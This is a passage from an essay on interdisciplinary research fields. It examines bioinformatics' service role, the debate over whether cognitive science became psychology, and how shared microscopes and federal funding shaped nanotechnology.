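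By 2017 two of the same researchers were somewhat more hopeful. Bartlett, Penders and Lewis (2017), in *Bioinformatics*, noted that bioinformaticians increasingly helped to design experiments instead of waiting for the data. This gives bioinformaticians influence over the question as well as the analysis. Bartlett and colleagues added that the credit bioinformaticians received had lagged well behind their new responsibility. They expected that independent researchers, service staff in universities and commercial suppliers would all do bioinformatics in the future.

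The service side has become more organised too. Many universities have set up core facilities, central units that analyse data for several research groups. One facility manager in the survey saw a large unmet need for people who could do this, perhaps with each group paying a share. EMBL reports that in 2021 it welcomed the first fellows of a programme meant to advance the careers of scientists who run research infrastructure. A core facility can offer steadier work than a series of short contracts, and its staff may answer to a bioinformatician. This makes the service role more comfortable, but it is still a service role because biologists bring the questions.

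Artificial intelligence has complicated the service role of bioinformatics. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI company, and EMBL released a database of protein structures predicted by DeepMind's program AlphaFold. Its developers trained the program on structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive over decades, and it begins a prediction by aligning the new protein with related sequences from public databases. In 2024 two of the developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

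The prize is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who only analyse biologists' data cannot get the main credit. But Hassabis and Jumper worked for a company that funded its own research, so they did not depend on biologists for promotion or grants. Their success therefore supports the view that control of jobs and money matters more than who produces the data.

AI could help or harm other bioinformaticians. A biologist can now look up a predicted structure that would once have required a specialist, and AI systems that write analysis code could take over some of the requests that the doctoral student found tiresome. Bioinformaticians might then spend more time on new methods and on checking results, or employers might hire fewer of them, especially at the junior level where people learn the work. We can't judge which is more likely from the interviews and survey, because the researchers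 finished them years before AlphaFold appeared.

### Results on the four tests

Bioinformatics passes the test of having its own degrees. Universities award undergraduate and doctoral degrees in bioinformatics, and people in the field teach and examine the students. It also passes the test of having its own journals and conferences. Bioinformaticians have refereed each other's work in dedicated journals since the 1980s, and they do not need a biologist's approval to publish a new algorithm.

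Bioinformatics partly passes the test on jobs, because the result depends on the employer. NCBI and the EBI offer careers in which people who know the field set the standards, and some universities have bioinformatics departments. Elsewhere, at least in Britain up to 2011, most of the surveyed academics worked in departments with another focus, and bioinformaticians complained that biologists judged their grants and promotions. The field would clearly pass if bioinformaticians could usually expect other bioinformaticians to decide their appointments and promotions, wherever they worked.

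Bioinformatics also only partly meets the criterion of a core curriculum. Most programmes teach some biology, programming, statistics and sequence analysis. But in 2014 an education group of the International Society for Computational Biology proposed guidelines that set out different skills for users of bioinformatics, bioinformatics scientists and bioinformatics engineers. The British interviewees had made a similar distinction between people who run the tools and people who develop them. Programmes can teach the same basics but differ in which of these roles they prepare students for.

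## Cognitive science and the dispute over whether it failed

Cognitive science studies minds as systems that represent and process information. Psychologists, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and linguists started it, and philosophers, neuroscientists and anthropologists joined them. It seemed better placed than bioinformatics to avoid a service role, because a foundation paid people to work across the disciplines and some universities created cognitive science departments. Yet in 2019 six researchers at the University of California, San Diego, which has one of the oldest such departments, concluded that cognitive science had never become a coherent field and that psychology had largely taken it over. Colleagues responded in eleven commentaries, and several accepted most of their figures but rejected the conclusion.

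### A theory of thinking that a computer can run

In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998), in *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society*, treat this collaboration as a model of what the field could do. None of the three had trained as a psychologist. Simon was an economist and political scientist, Newell was a systems researcher with a background in mathematics, and Shaw was an expert programmer.

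The program worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms. One early theorem is that if a statement implies its own negation, the negation is true. In symbols, this is (A → not-A) → not-A. The program looked for an axiom that it could turn into the theorem:

1. One axiom is (A or A) → A.
2. An axiom holds for any statement, so we can put not-A in place of A. This gives (not-A or not-A) → not-A.
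3. The book defines "X → Y" as "not-X or Y", so "not-A or not-A" is another way to write A → not-A. Making that replacement gives (A → not-A) → not-A, which is the theorem.

When no axiom or earlier theorem fitted, the Logic Theorist worked backwards. To prove B, it searched for a known result of the form "X → B" and then tried to prove X. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter. A program that generated every possible proof in turn would eventually find proofs too, but it would take far too long. The Logic Theorist instead used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but can miss the answer.

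People presumably use heuristics as well, since nobody can check every possible proof. Newell and Simon then asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems and compared the transcripts with the step-by-step record of a later program, the General Problem Solver. Differences between the person's steps and the program's counted against the program as a theory of human thought.

Psychologists gave AI researchers data on human problem solving and got running models in return. These models helped psychologists find missing steps that they could overlook in a verbal theory, because a program with a missing step stops or gives a wrong answer. AI researchers got ideas about how to search from humans, the only creatures known to solve such varied problems. The two groups did not have to share a purpose. An engineer could want a program that proved theorems by any means, while a psychologist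 wanted one that made the same mistakes as a student.

### Sloan money, a journal and a society

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made cognitive science one of its special programmes in the late 1970s. Accounts of its spending range from about $15 million to $20 million, and the recipients included MIT, Berkeley and San Diego. In 1978 the psychologist George Miller and two colleagues wrote a report for the foundation on the state of the field. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) quotes the report's claim that researchers already shared an objective, "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain realises them. A diagram in the report linked six disciplines: psychology, AI, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology.

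A shared goal on paper gives fields less reason to work together than shared stakes do. An AI researcher could build a useful program without learning anything about people, and an anthropologist could study how a community classifies plants without using a computer.

Miller later recalled that universities had to spend the grants on communication between disciplines. At San Diego the money helped bring in Geoffrey Hinton, who had a doctorate in AI and came to work with psychologists on neural networks. Such fellowships were hybrid positions, but they were temporary, and fellows who wanted a permanent post still needed a department to hire them.

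The journal *Cognitive Science* started in 1977, before the report. Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, who worked in AI, founded it with Allan Collins and Donald Norman, psychologists who leaned strongly towards AI. Collins complained in the first issue that existing journals followed disciplinary lines, so people who approached the same problems from different disciplines had nowhere to discuss them. In 1979 Schank, Collins and Norman incorporated the Cognitive Science Society, and its first annual meeting had 34 presentations.

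The philosopher Paul Thagard (2005), in *Being Interdisciplinary*, used Galison's trading zones to explain why cognitive science had grown. He examined the people, places, organisations, ideas and methods that sustained exchange between disciplines. In the 1960s and 1970s, several universities provided places for this exchange. Gentner recounts that at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, young psychologists met the linguist Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Nelson Goodman and visiting European psychologists who had never accepted behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should study only behaviour, not mental processes.

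Thagard's detailed example is research on analogy, including his own. The psychologist Dedre Gentner had proposed that people understand the comparison of an atom to the solar system by matching relations. Electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun, and it does not matter that the sun is hot and yellow. She and the computer scientists Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus turned this idea into a program that finds the best match between two descriptions. Thagard and the psychologist Keith Holyoak built a competing program. The two groups could then argue about which program matched people's judgments better, which is much easier to settle than a disagreement between two definitions of analogy.

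Thagard called cognitive science one of the major interdisciplinary successes of the twentieth century, and counted more than sixty university programmes in North America and Europe. His explanation of its success is plausible, but he did not compare it with fields that had similar people and places and did not succeed. He also uses "trading zone" loosely. In *Brains to Social Sciences*, a 3:16 AM interview, he defines an intellectual trading zone as the institutions, such as universities, conferences and publications, where people can exchange ideas. By that definition, a trading zone exists as long as the conference does, even if nearly everyone there comes from one discipline.

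### How the field looked in 1998

Schunn and colleagues wanted to know whether members of the society were integrating their disciplines or only presenting them side by side. They examined 221 articles from *Cognitive Science*: 73 from 1977–1981, 75 from 1984–1988 and 73 from 1991–1995. They recorded each first author's department and whether the article reported an experiment, a computer simulation, both or neither. For nine of those years, they also classified the articles' references, more than 5,000 in all.

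Psychologists and computer scientists wrote most of the articles in every period. Many authors cited linguistics, but linguists never wrote more than 4% of the articles, and they had little to gain by writing more. *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal in linguistics, did not cite *Cognitive Science* in the three years the researchers checked.

At first, authors cited computer science more than any other discipline. Its share of citations then fell by 40% and later recovered to a little over a fifth. The fall coincided with the founding of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which gave AI researchers another place to present their work. The study did not follow individual researchers, so it can't establish that AAAI drew them away, but the timing suggests it may have. An AI researcher who no longer cared about human data would also have lost little by leaving.

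Despite this imbalance, Schunn and colleagues thought a separate discipline was emerging. First authors from cognitive science departments had been rare but now accounted for almost a fifth of articles. A database search found at least 47 cognitive science departments and institutes worldwide by 1996. The share of articles that combined simulation with experimental data had nearly doubled since the 1980s. In the latest period, 93% of articles took at least 5% of their citations from cognitive science itself.

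The researchers also sent a questionnaire to everyone with a co-written paper at the society's 1995 meeting. About a third replied, and 57% of the papers they described had authors from different disciplines. These interdisciplinary authors were more likely than authors from the same discipline to say they had worked as equals, even when one was a professor and the other a student. This contrasts clearly with the complaints of British bioinformaticians. However, the interdisciplinary authors did not rate their projects as more successful. They valued their partners' different ideas but also complained that the ideas were too different.

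Papers by a single author were also about as likely to combine simulation with experimental data as papers by mixed teams, a result that seems more important for what happened later. Psychologists had learned to write simulations, and so had acquired contributory expertise in modelling. Computer scientists had begun to model psychologists' results but still ran no experiments. Advocates of integration hope for psychologists to gain this kind of expertise, but it made the exchange less necessary, because a psychologist who could write a model no longer needed a computer scientist. Biologists, by contrast, could not have replaced GenBank by learning to program.

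### The case that cognitive science failed

Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, tested the field against what they took to be its original aim, a single science with a cohesive subject, complementary methods and integrated theories. They used four indicators:

| Indicator | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Affiliations in the 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Psychology far ahead, anthropology practically absent |
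| Citations | Journals that cited *Cognitive Science*, or that it cited, in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Mostly psychology, little neuroscience, no anthropology or philosophy |
| Teaching staff | Subjects of the doctorates held by staff in departments that award PhDs | Mainly the founding disciplines, in very unequal shares, with no anthropologists |
| Degrees | Required courses for bachelor's degrees in North America | No subject required everywhere |

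In *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*, Goldrick (2025) again presented figures on cognitive science degrees, this time at a round table of the Cognitive Science Society. Of 33 institutions that offered a bachelor's degree in cognitive science, only eight drew more than half of their required courses from cognitive science itself. Eighteen drew a quarter or less, and seven of those 18 required no course explicitly about cognitive science. No subject, including psychology, was a core requirement at more than 80% of the institutions, and no institution required anthropology.

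Núñez and colleagues blame this partly on the loss of a shared theory. The founders had mostly treated thinking as computation on symbols. From the 1980s, some researchers replaced the symbols with neural networks, and others argued that cognition depends on the body, on tools or on culture. The word "cognitive" also came to mean different things. Cognitive linguistics, for example, began as a rebellion against Chomsky's linguistics, which had helped to found cognitive science, and textbooks on cognitive psychology can leave out Jean Piaget, who spent his career studying how children think.

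They use the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea of a research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions and make progress by predicting new facts. On their reading, cognitive science lost its hard core everywhere except in cognitive psychology. Psychologists came to dominate the field mainly because they stayed while researchers in the other disciplines lost interest.

### Which facts were in dispute

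Nobody in the debate seems to deny that psychologists are the largest group. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, agrees that the balance has changed, and he worries most about the declining use of computational methods. A later comparison with mainstream psychology, by Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, covers the years from 2012 to 2022. The estimates of psychology's share differ because the researchers counted different things:

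| Study | What it counted | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|
| Schunn and colleagues | First authors' departments in *Cognitive Science*, 1977–1995 | About 35% |
| Gentner | Authors in the journal's first two issues of 1978 and of 2008 | About 25%, then over 50% |
| Cooper | Disciplines named by people who submitted papers, 2002–2006 and 2015–2019 | 78%, then 71% |
| Abburu and Mukherjee | First authors' departments in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, 2012–2022 | 57% |

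We cannot join these numbers into one trend, because Cooper's percentages add up to more than 100. Submitters could evidently name several disciplines, which raises every discipline's share. His figures suggest that psychology's growth has levelled off. But the share of submissions from AI and computer science fell from 25% to 12% over the same period, which matters more for a field that began with an exchange between psychology and AI.

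Abburu and Mukherjee's comparison is less conclusive than their title suggests. They found that 57% of first authors in the cognitive science journals came from psychology departments, compared with 59% in *Psychological Science*, a leading general psychology journal. Eight of the ten most frequent keywords were the same in cognitive science and psychology journals, and the main difference was that cognitive scientists did more computational modelling. However, Abburu and Mukherjee counted *Cognition* as a cognitive science journal, and Schunn and colleagues had already found that it published many psychology experiments and few simulations. A department's name is also a poor guide to what its members do, since about four in ten first authors in *Psychological Science* worked outside psychology departments. Abburu and Mukherjee also cite two studies from 2022 that found that the field was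 becoming more interdisciplinary.

Christian Schunn, who had led the 1998 study, accepted that cognitive psychologists had always been the most prominent group in the field. In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (Schunn, 2019), he objected to how Núñez and colleagues had analysed citations. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each journal on its own and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until all the journals form one tree. A journal with strong links to several disciplines has no proper place in such a tree.

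Suppose *Cognitive Science* has a similarity of 0.60 to a psychology journal and 0.55 to an AI journal, and the similarity between those two journals is only 0.10. The method first joins *Cognitive Science* to the psychology journal. If we measure similarity between groups by averaging, the AI journal's similarity to the pair is (0.55 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.325. The finished tree therefore places *Cognitive Science* inside psychology, with AI some distance away, although its links to the two fields are almost equally strong.

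Other methods do show the journal between fields. In *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*, Goldstone and Leydesdorff (2006) found that chains of citations between journals in different fields would be far longer without it. Their sample favours this result, because they included only journals that cited *Cognitive Science* or that it cited. *Dynamic Animations of Journal Maps* (2009) followed the journal over several years and also placed it between fields, but the journal's close link with computer science in 2004 was an exception. In *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, which starts from the references in individual articles, Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012) warned that interdisciplinarity "may not provide a stable equilibrium." Núñez and colleagues cite Leydesdorff and Goldstone's work as evidence that the journal has been moving back into cognitive psychology.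 Schunn's objection is therefore right about the trees, but it does not show that the journal has stayed broad, and it does not affect the figures for authors, staff and degrees.

Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, pointed to the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which started in 2009. In its first ten years it published 42 collections of articles on particular topics, 13 of which included anthropological work. About 12% of the individual contributions dealt with anthropology or culture, or used anthropological methods. The difference between the two journals is real, but editors of *Topics* deliberately look for neglected subjects. Its contents show what the field can publish when editors seek out such work, while *Cognitive Science* is a better guide to what people submit unprompted.

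Bender also explained why citation counts may miss anthropological work. She considers one article in *Cognitive Science* a model of interdisciplinary work. It cites 51 sources. More than half are anthropological, but only two appeared in anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish in books and in journals of other fields.

### What would have counted as success

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what standard to judge the field by. Gentner asked two of the founders whether they had intended a cohesive science with integrated theories. Norman replied that he had "most definitely" not expected a single coherent view of cognition, and that no discipline has one. Collins said he had not thought about the question and had wanted a journal for theoretical exchange between AI, psychology and computational linguistics. Cooper also argues that many early researchers never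 aimed at integration.

This is useful evidence against the claim that everyone wanted one unified science. But Gentner asked only two people about their intentions, some forty years later, and sent the question with an article that called their field a failure. Miller and the others who wrote the Sloan report may have hoped for more. Founders' intentions also don't settle whether a field failed, since it can fail at something they never attempted or become a discipline without anyone having planned it.

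Gentner thinks a single theory would have harmed the field. She compares cognitive science to a group of people who speak different languages and have gathered to solve a common problem. They are unlikely to develop one new language, but each can learn a second or third, and most of the useful conversations will be between two or three of them. When neural network researchers challenged symbolic models in the 1980s, the dispute was fierce, but the society's journal and meetings were open to both sides. In Collins and colleagues' typology, Gentner is defending a fractionated trading zone, which can work well for decades without producing a discipline. She agrees with Núñez and colleagues that psychology's dominance is a threat, because the exchange she describes needs researchers from more than one discipline.

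Schunn objects to using physics as the model of a mature science. Most introductory physics is more than a century old, while psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting, which they have studied since 1880. He also sees the differences between departments as sensible given limited resources. A small department cannot cover six disciplines, so one specialises in linguistics and another in neuroscience. This variety also means that a cut in neuroscience funding will not damage every department. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, go further and describe the field as thriving in research and education. They work at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which has a cognitive science department, so they know the field from one of the places where it is strongest.

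In a 2020 reply to their critics, Núñez and colleagues repeated their earlier distinction between a multidisciplinary programme and an interdisciplinary field. They argued that cognitive science began as several disciplines side by side and stayed that way. They added that the missing curriculum and the imbalance between disciplines were facts, whatever the founders had wanted.

Both sides seem partly right. The lack of a shared theory is weak evidence of failure, because physicists do not fully agree either, and physics departments still train and hire both theorists and experimenters. The lack of shared courses and jobs is a more serious problem, because researchers can disagree about theory indefinitely as long as stable departments keep employing them. In defending pluralism, Gentner does not address how the next generation of cognitive scientists will get trained and hired.

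### How psychology absorbed the exchange

Psychologists did not have to plan this absorption, because their discipline is so large. Bender estimates that psychology has ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors to cognitive science as anthropology does. If every discipline sent the same small fraction of its members to the society's meetings, most attendees would still be psychologists.

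Once one group is the majority, its reviewing habits can drive the others away. Gentner complains that reviewers for the journal and the conference insisted on experiments with human subjects in every paper, even when a computer simulation or an analysis of recorded language would have been enough. An AI researcher who receives such a review is likely to submit the next paper elsewhere. Psychologists then make up a larger share of future reviewers, and they find it easier to recognise good work in their own area.

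Researchers in the other disciplines also had attractive alternatives to cognitive science. AI researchers had AAAI, and Gentner notes that many of them now work in companies on projects that do not require them to think about the nature of cognition. Neuroscientists had cognitive neuroscience, which competed with cognitive science for their attention. According to Miller, one of the smaller Sloan grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school and helped him start the new field, which later acquired its own journal and society.

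It is hard to tell how much psychologists pushed the others out and how much the others left by choice. Núñez and colleagues favour loss of interest as the explanation. Gentner gives more weight to reviewers and editors, though she admits that part of the imbalance is beyond their control. Rejection rates by discipline would help decide between these explanations. If AI papers were rejected no more often than psychology papers while AI submissions fell by half, reviewers would be an unlikely cause.

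Psychology changed too. In the 1950s behaviourism dominated American psychology, and a psychologist who proposed hidden mental structures risked looking unscientific. Gentner says that cognitive psychologists can now theorise about such structures and build elaborate computer models of them, and that psychology has become far more interesting as a result. According to Abburu and Mukherjee, Cooper thinks cognitive psychology is itself turning into cognitive science. If so, psychology took over the journal and the meetings but also adopted much of the founders' programme.

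Gravitational-wave researchers expect something similar from astronomy and have little reason to regret it. In cognitive science, mainly the smaller partners suffered. Anthropologists contributed influential ideas, such as Edwin Hutchins's work on distributed cognition, which treats a ship's crew and its instruments as one thinking system. Bender observes that later researchers tend to forget where such ideas came from, so an idea can survive without creating any posts for anthropologists.

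### Language models and the exchange with AI

AI's withdrawal looks odd in hindsight, because cognitive scientists worked early on what became the main method for training language models. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman, a linguist at San Diego, published an article in *Cognitive Science* about a small neural network he had trained to predict the next word in simple sentences. The network was given no rules of grammar, but its internal states grouped nouns separately from verbs. Companies now train language models on the same task with far more text. AI researchers did most of that later work, at their own conferences and in companies.

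In *Introduction to topiCS Volume 14, Issue 4*, Bender (2022) observed that the debate over psychology's dominance had mostly overlooked AI's withdrawal, and she introduced articles that called for closer ties. The Cognitive Science Society's 2024 annual meeting included a discussion group on whether AI was a "transformative tool or disruptive force" for the study of cognition (*Program for the 46th Annual Meeting*, 2024).

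The original exchange has resumed in at least one project. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had trained further on the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than many models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Critics replied that predicting choices does not explain them, since nobody knows whether the model reaches its choices as people do. Newell and Simon had the same problem with their programs, but they could read every step the programs took.

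The exchange is less equal now. Binz and colleagues started from a model that Meta had built for other purposes, and Meta did not need their results to improve it. Language models may therefore give psychologists a new research tool without giving AI companies a reason to return to cognitive science. The affiliation data can't yet show whether this is happening, because Abburu and Mukherjee's figures end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

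### How cognitive science does on the four tests

Cognitive science passes the test of having its own degrees at undergraduate level, but only barely at doctoral level. Thagard counted more than sixty programmes, and Schunn and colleagues counted at least 47 departments and institutes. Núñez and colleagues, however, report that no more than a handful of departments have ever awarded PhDs in the field. These counts are compatible, since a university can run a programme by combining courses from departments it already has.

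Cognitive science passes the test of having its own journals and conferences. It has had a journal since 1977 and an annual meeting since 1979, and both are open to work that a psychology journal might find too computational. But it passes less clearly than it once did, because some reviewers apply psychology's standards and demand an experiment in every paper.

Cognitive science mostly fails the test of having its own jobs. San Diego, Johns Hopkins and Rensselaer have departments that can hire and promote cognitive scientists, but elsewhere staff usually belong to a host discipline. Goldrick describes a programme with no department of its own and half a post specific to cognitive science. Even the strong departments recruit mainly people with doctorates in the founding disciplines. According to *Cognitive Science Honors the Memory of Jeffrey Elman*, Elman was at first unsure that he belonged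 when he moved from linguistics to the cognitive science department. The specialisation that Schunn defends may make it harder for departments to hire each other's graduates, since someone trained in a department strong in neuroscience may not suit one built around linguistics. A handful of departments can hardly provide the national labour market that, on Abbott's account, keeps a discipline alive.

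Cognitive science also fails the test of having an agreed core curriculum. Schunn's reply that psychology might fail it too is not quite convincing, because almost every psychology degree includes an introductory course, statistics and research methods, even though psychologists disagree about forgetting. A cognitive science degree need not include any particular subject. In Goldrick's example, only two of the degree's fourteen courses are required courses designed for cognitive science students. He proposes introductory courses that make students practise moving between disciplines, such as one at Franklin & Marshall College that examines morality through philosophy, psychology, anthropology, neuroscience and AI.

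## Nanotechnology with shared microscopes and large public funding

Nanotechnology is research and engineering on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A strand of DNA is about two nanometres wide. The field had two advantages that cognitive science lacked. In the 1980s, physicists, chemists, biologists and engineers came to want the same new microscopes, and from 2001 the United States government spent more on nanotechnology each year than the Sloan Foundation spent on cognitive science in total. Even so, most nanotechnology researchers still work in departments of chemistry, physics, materials science or engineering. People who study publications have long disagreed about how much these researchers exchange with one another.

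### Microscopes without lenses

Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built the first scanning tunnelling microscope at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1981. A sharp metal tip moves across a conducting surface, less than a nanometre above it. In quantum mechanics, an electron has a small chance of crossing such a gap even when it lacks the energy to get over the barrier, an effect called tunnelling. If there is a small voltage *V* between the tip and the surface, these crossings add up to a current:

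*I* ∝ *V* e^(−2κ*d*)

Here *d* is the width of the gap, and κ depends on how tightly the metal holds its electrons. If removing an electron from the metal takes 4 electronvolts, 2κ is about 20.5 per nanometre. Widening the gap by a tenth of a nanometre, which is less than the width of an atom, then cuts the current to about an eighth. This sensitivity also means the tip need not be perfect, because an atom that sticks out 0.2 nanometres further than its neighbours carries about 60 times as much current as each of them.

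The tip sits on a ceramic that stretches or shrinks very slightly when the voltage across it changes. As the tip scans the surface line by line, a circuit raises or lowers it to keep the current constant, and a computer plots the tip's height. The current also depends on how electrons behave at each point, so the picture is only approximately a map of the atoms. Surface physicists were interested in both the arrangement of the atoms and the behavior of the electrons.

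The microscope could also help them with a puzzle. They had known since the late 1950s that the atoms on one face of a silicon crystal rearrange into a pattern that repeats every seven atoms, but could not agree on where the atoms were. In 1983 Binnig, Rohrer and their colleagues published a picture of the pattern, which persuaded many sceptics that the microscope worked. Binnig and Rohrer shared the Nobel Prize in Physics three years later.

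The tunnelling microscope works only on samples that conduct electricity, which rules out most of what biologists study. In 1986 Binnig, Calvin Quate of Stanford University and Christoph Gerber of IBM introduced the atomic force microscope. Its tip sits at the end of a cantilever, a tiny flexible strip that bends when atoms in the sample push or pull on the tip. The force is the strip's stiffness multiplied by how far it bends, so if a strip with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre bends by 0.1 nanometres, the force is 10⁻¹¹ newtons.

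Later designs bounce a laser off the back of the strip to measure the bending. If the strip is a tenth of a millimetre long and the light detector is five centimetres away, a bend of 0.1 nanometres moves the spot of light by about 150 nanometres, which ordinary electronics can detect. This microscope can image insulators, and it works in air and under water. Biologists could examine proteins and cells in salt solution, chemists could look at molecules on an electrode, and engineers could measure the roughness of a computer disk.

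### How the microscopes spread

In *Instrumental Community* (2011), the historian Cyrus Mody follows the people who built, used, sold and promoted these microscopes. They shared an instrument but not a discipline. Groups at IBM and Bell Labs mostly wanted to study metals and semiconductors in a very high vacuum, and they judged a new microscope by whether it could reproduce the silicon picture. Quate's group at Stanford and Paul Hansma's at the University of California, Santa Barbara, cared less about surface physics. They built cheaper microscopes that worked in air or water and tried them on many kinds of samples.

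Researchers could not easily learn from a paper how to shield a microscope from vibration or recognise a bad tip, so groups exchanged students, visitors, samples and parts as well as drafts. Early builders made one such part, the cantilever, by gluing fragments of diamond onto strips of foil by hand. Quate's group learned to make cantilevers in batches on silicon wafers, as chip makers do, and gave some to other laboratories. A biologist with an interesting protein could offer it to a group that had a microscope and needed samples to image.

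Firms soon joined the exchange. Virgil Elings, a Santa Barbara physicist who ran a master's programme in scientific instruments, co-founded Digital Instruments in 1987. The company turned designs from Hansma's laboratory into products and hired people trained there. The laboratory, in turn, got commercial instruments to test and improve. Sang-il Park, who had worked with Quate, co-founded a competitor.

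The exchange also produced mistakes that no group could easily catch alone. Several laboratories published tunnelling-microscope images of what looked like DNA on graphite, a popular surface because it is flat and easy to clean. In 1991 two chemists at the University of Utah showed that bare graphite can produce similar twisted shapes. Biologists knew what DNA should look like, but interpreting the images correctly also required someone who knew how graphite can produce misleading shapes.

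The microscopes met the condition of a shared instrument for about a decade, but it is less clear whether they did afterward. In the early 1980s, a biologist who wanted images from one needed a physicist who could build it. By the mid-1990s, the biologist could buy one and hire a student who knew how to run it. Unlike a public sequence database, a commercial microscope can spread to every discipline while making the disciplines less dependent on each other.

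### One name for work already under way

In the late 1990s Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), and officials at other agencies prepared a plan for federal spending on nanotechnology. President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and it began with the 2001 budget. Its supporters could point to memorable pictures, including one from 1990 of the letters "IBM", which the company's researchers had spelled with 35 xenon atoms using a tunnelling microscope. Roco also predicted that nanotechnology would converge with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science.

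The initiative has no research budget of its own. Each agency reports how much of its spending it counts as nanotechnology, and a coordinating office adds up the figures. A physicist who already had a grant for work on thin films could therefore become part of the initiative without changing anything in the laboratory. The initiative's budget supplements give these totals, in billions of dollars:

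| Five years from | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2001** | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| **2006** | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 1.91 |
| **2011** | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.50 |

The 2009 figure leaves out about half a billion dollars of economic stimulus money. Spending later rose again, and the White House requested about $2.2 billion for 2025. By then the official total since 2001 had passed $40 billion. Not all of it was new money, because the agencies would have paid for some of the research anyway.

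Some of the money did encourage people to work across disciplines. NSF started its Nanoscale Interdisciplinary Research Teams programme in 2001, and *How interdisciplinary is nanotechnology?* (Porter and Youtie, 2009) reports that each project had to have at least three co-principal investigators. This is a weaker link between disciplines than a hybrid position, because three professors can share a grant for four years while their own departments still decide their promotions. The rule also does not require them to come from different disciplines.

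The government also paid for shared facilities. The Department of Energy built five nanoscience centres at its national laboratories, and NSF supported a succession of networks of university clean rooms, where visitors can use machines that are too expensive for one group. These facilities fit the definition of a shared instrument better than a microscope on a laboratory bench does. However, visitors can make a device there and then go back to their own department. Some of the facilities were older than the initiative. Cornell University opened one for "submicron structures" in 1977 and later adopted the prefix "nano".

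Congress wrote the initiative into law in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. The Act set spending levels only for 2005 to 2008, but it has no end date, and the agencies kept funding the work from their ordinary budgets. NSF's ten-year funding for its most recent network of facilities, which had 16 sites, ended in 2025. NSF planned a successor that would also serve quantum technology, so the facilities may well outlast nanotechnology's status as a separate priority.

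### Measuring whether the disciplines mixed

Meyer and Persson reported in *Nanotechnology-interdisciplinarity, patterns of collaboration and differences in application* (1998) that an exceptionally high share of nanotechnology publications spanned more than one field. This supported what officials were saying when they planned the initiative.

In *Multidisciplinarity, interdisciplinarity, and patterns of research collaboration in nanoscience and nanotechnology* (2004), the philosopher of chemistry Joachim Schummer examined more than 600 papers published in nanotechnology journals in 2002 and 2003. He used the authors' departments to identify their disciplines, then looked at which disciplines wrote papers together. The pattern was similar to that in ordinary disciplinary research, with physicists mostly writing with physicists and chemists with chemists. He concluded that nanotechnology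 consisted of several largely separate fields with little in common besides the prefix "nano".

Porter and Youtie looked at citations instead. They searched for nano-related terms, collected just over 508,000 papers from 1991 to mid-2008, and sorted the journals into 175 subject categories. About 7,000 of the 2008 papers were in chemistry journals. Of these, 91% cited at least one paper in materials science, and 77% cited at least one in the biomedical sciences.

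One citation is a low bar, since half of the 2008 papers had at least 28 references. Porter and Youtie's other measure, an integration score, is more demanding:

*I* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

In this formula, *p*ᵢ is the share of a paper's references that fall in category *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between categories *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every pair of categories, including each category with itself. The score is the average difference between the categories of two references drawn at random. A paper that cites only one category scores 0.

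The average score for nanotechnology papers had risen since 1991, reaching 0.64 in 2008. That was higher than the 2005 averages for mathematics (0.29) and electrical engineering (0.53), but about the same as those for neuroscience (0.64) and biotechnology (0.65). In atomic and molecular physics, nanotechnology papers scored 0.61 and papers in general scored 0.60. *Locating Nanotechnology Among the Disciplines* also concludes that nanotechnology is multidisciplinary but so are many other fields. Porter and Youtie therefore have good evidence that nanotechnologists read outside their own discipline, but much weaker evidence that nanotechnology was unusually multidisciplinary.

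The field's boundaries are also hard to define. Leydesdorff and Zhou (2009) identified a core group of journals by how often they lie on the citation paths between others. They then checked whether nanotechnology patents cited a similar core, but the patents mostly cited general science journals, which don't help define a boundary.

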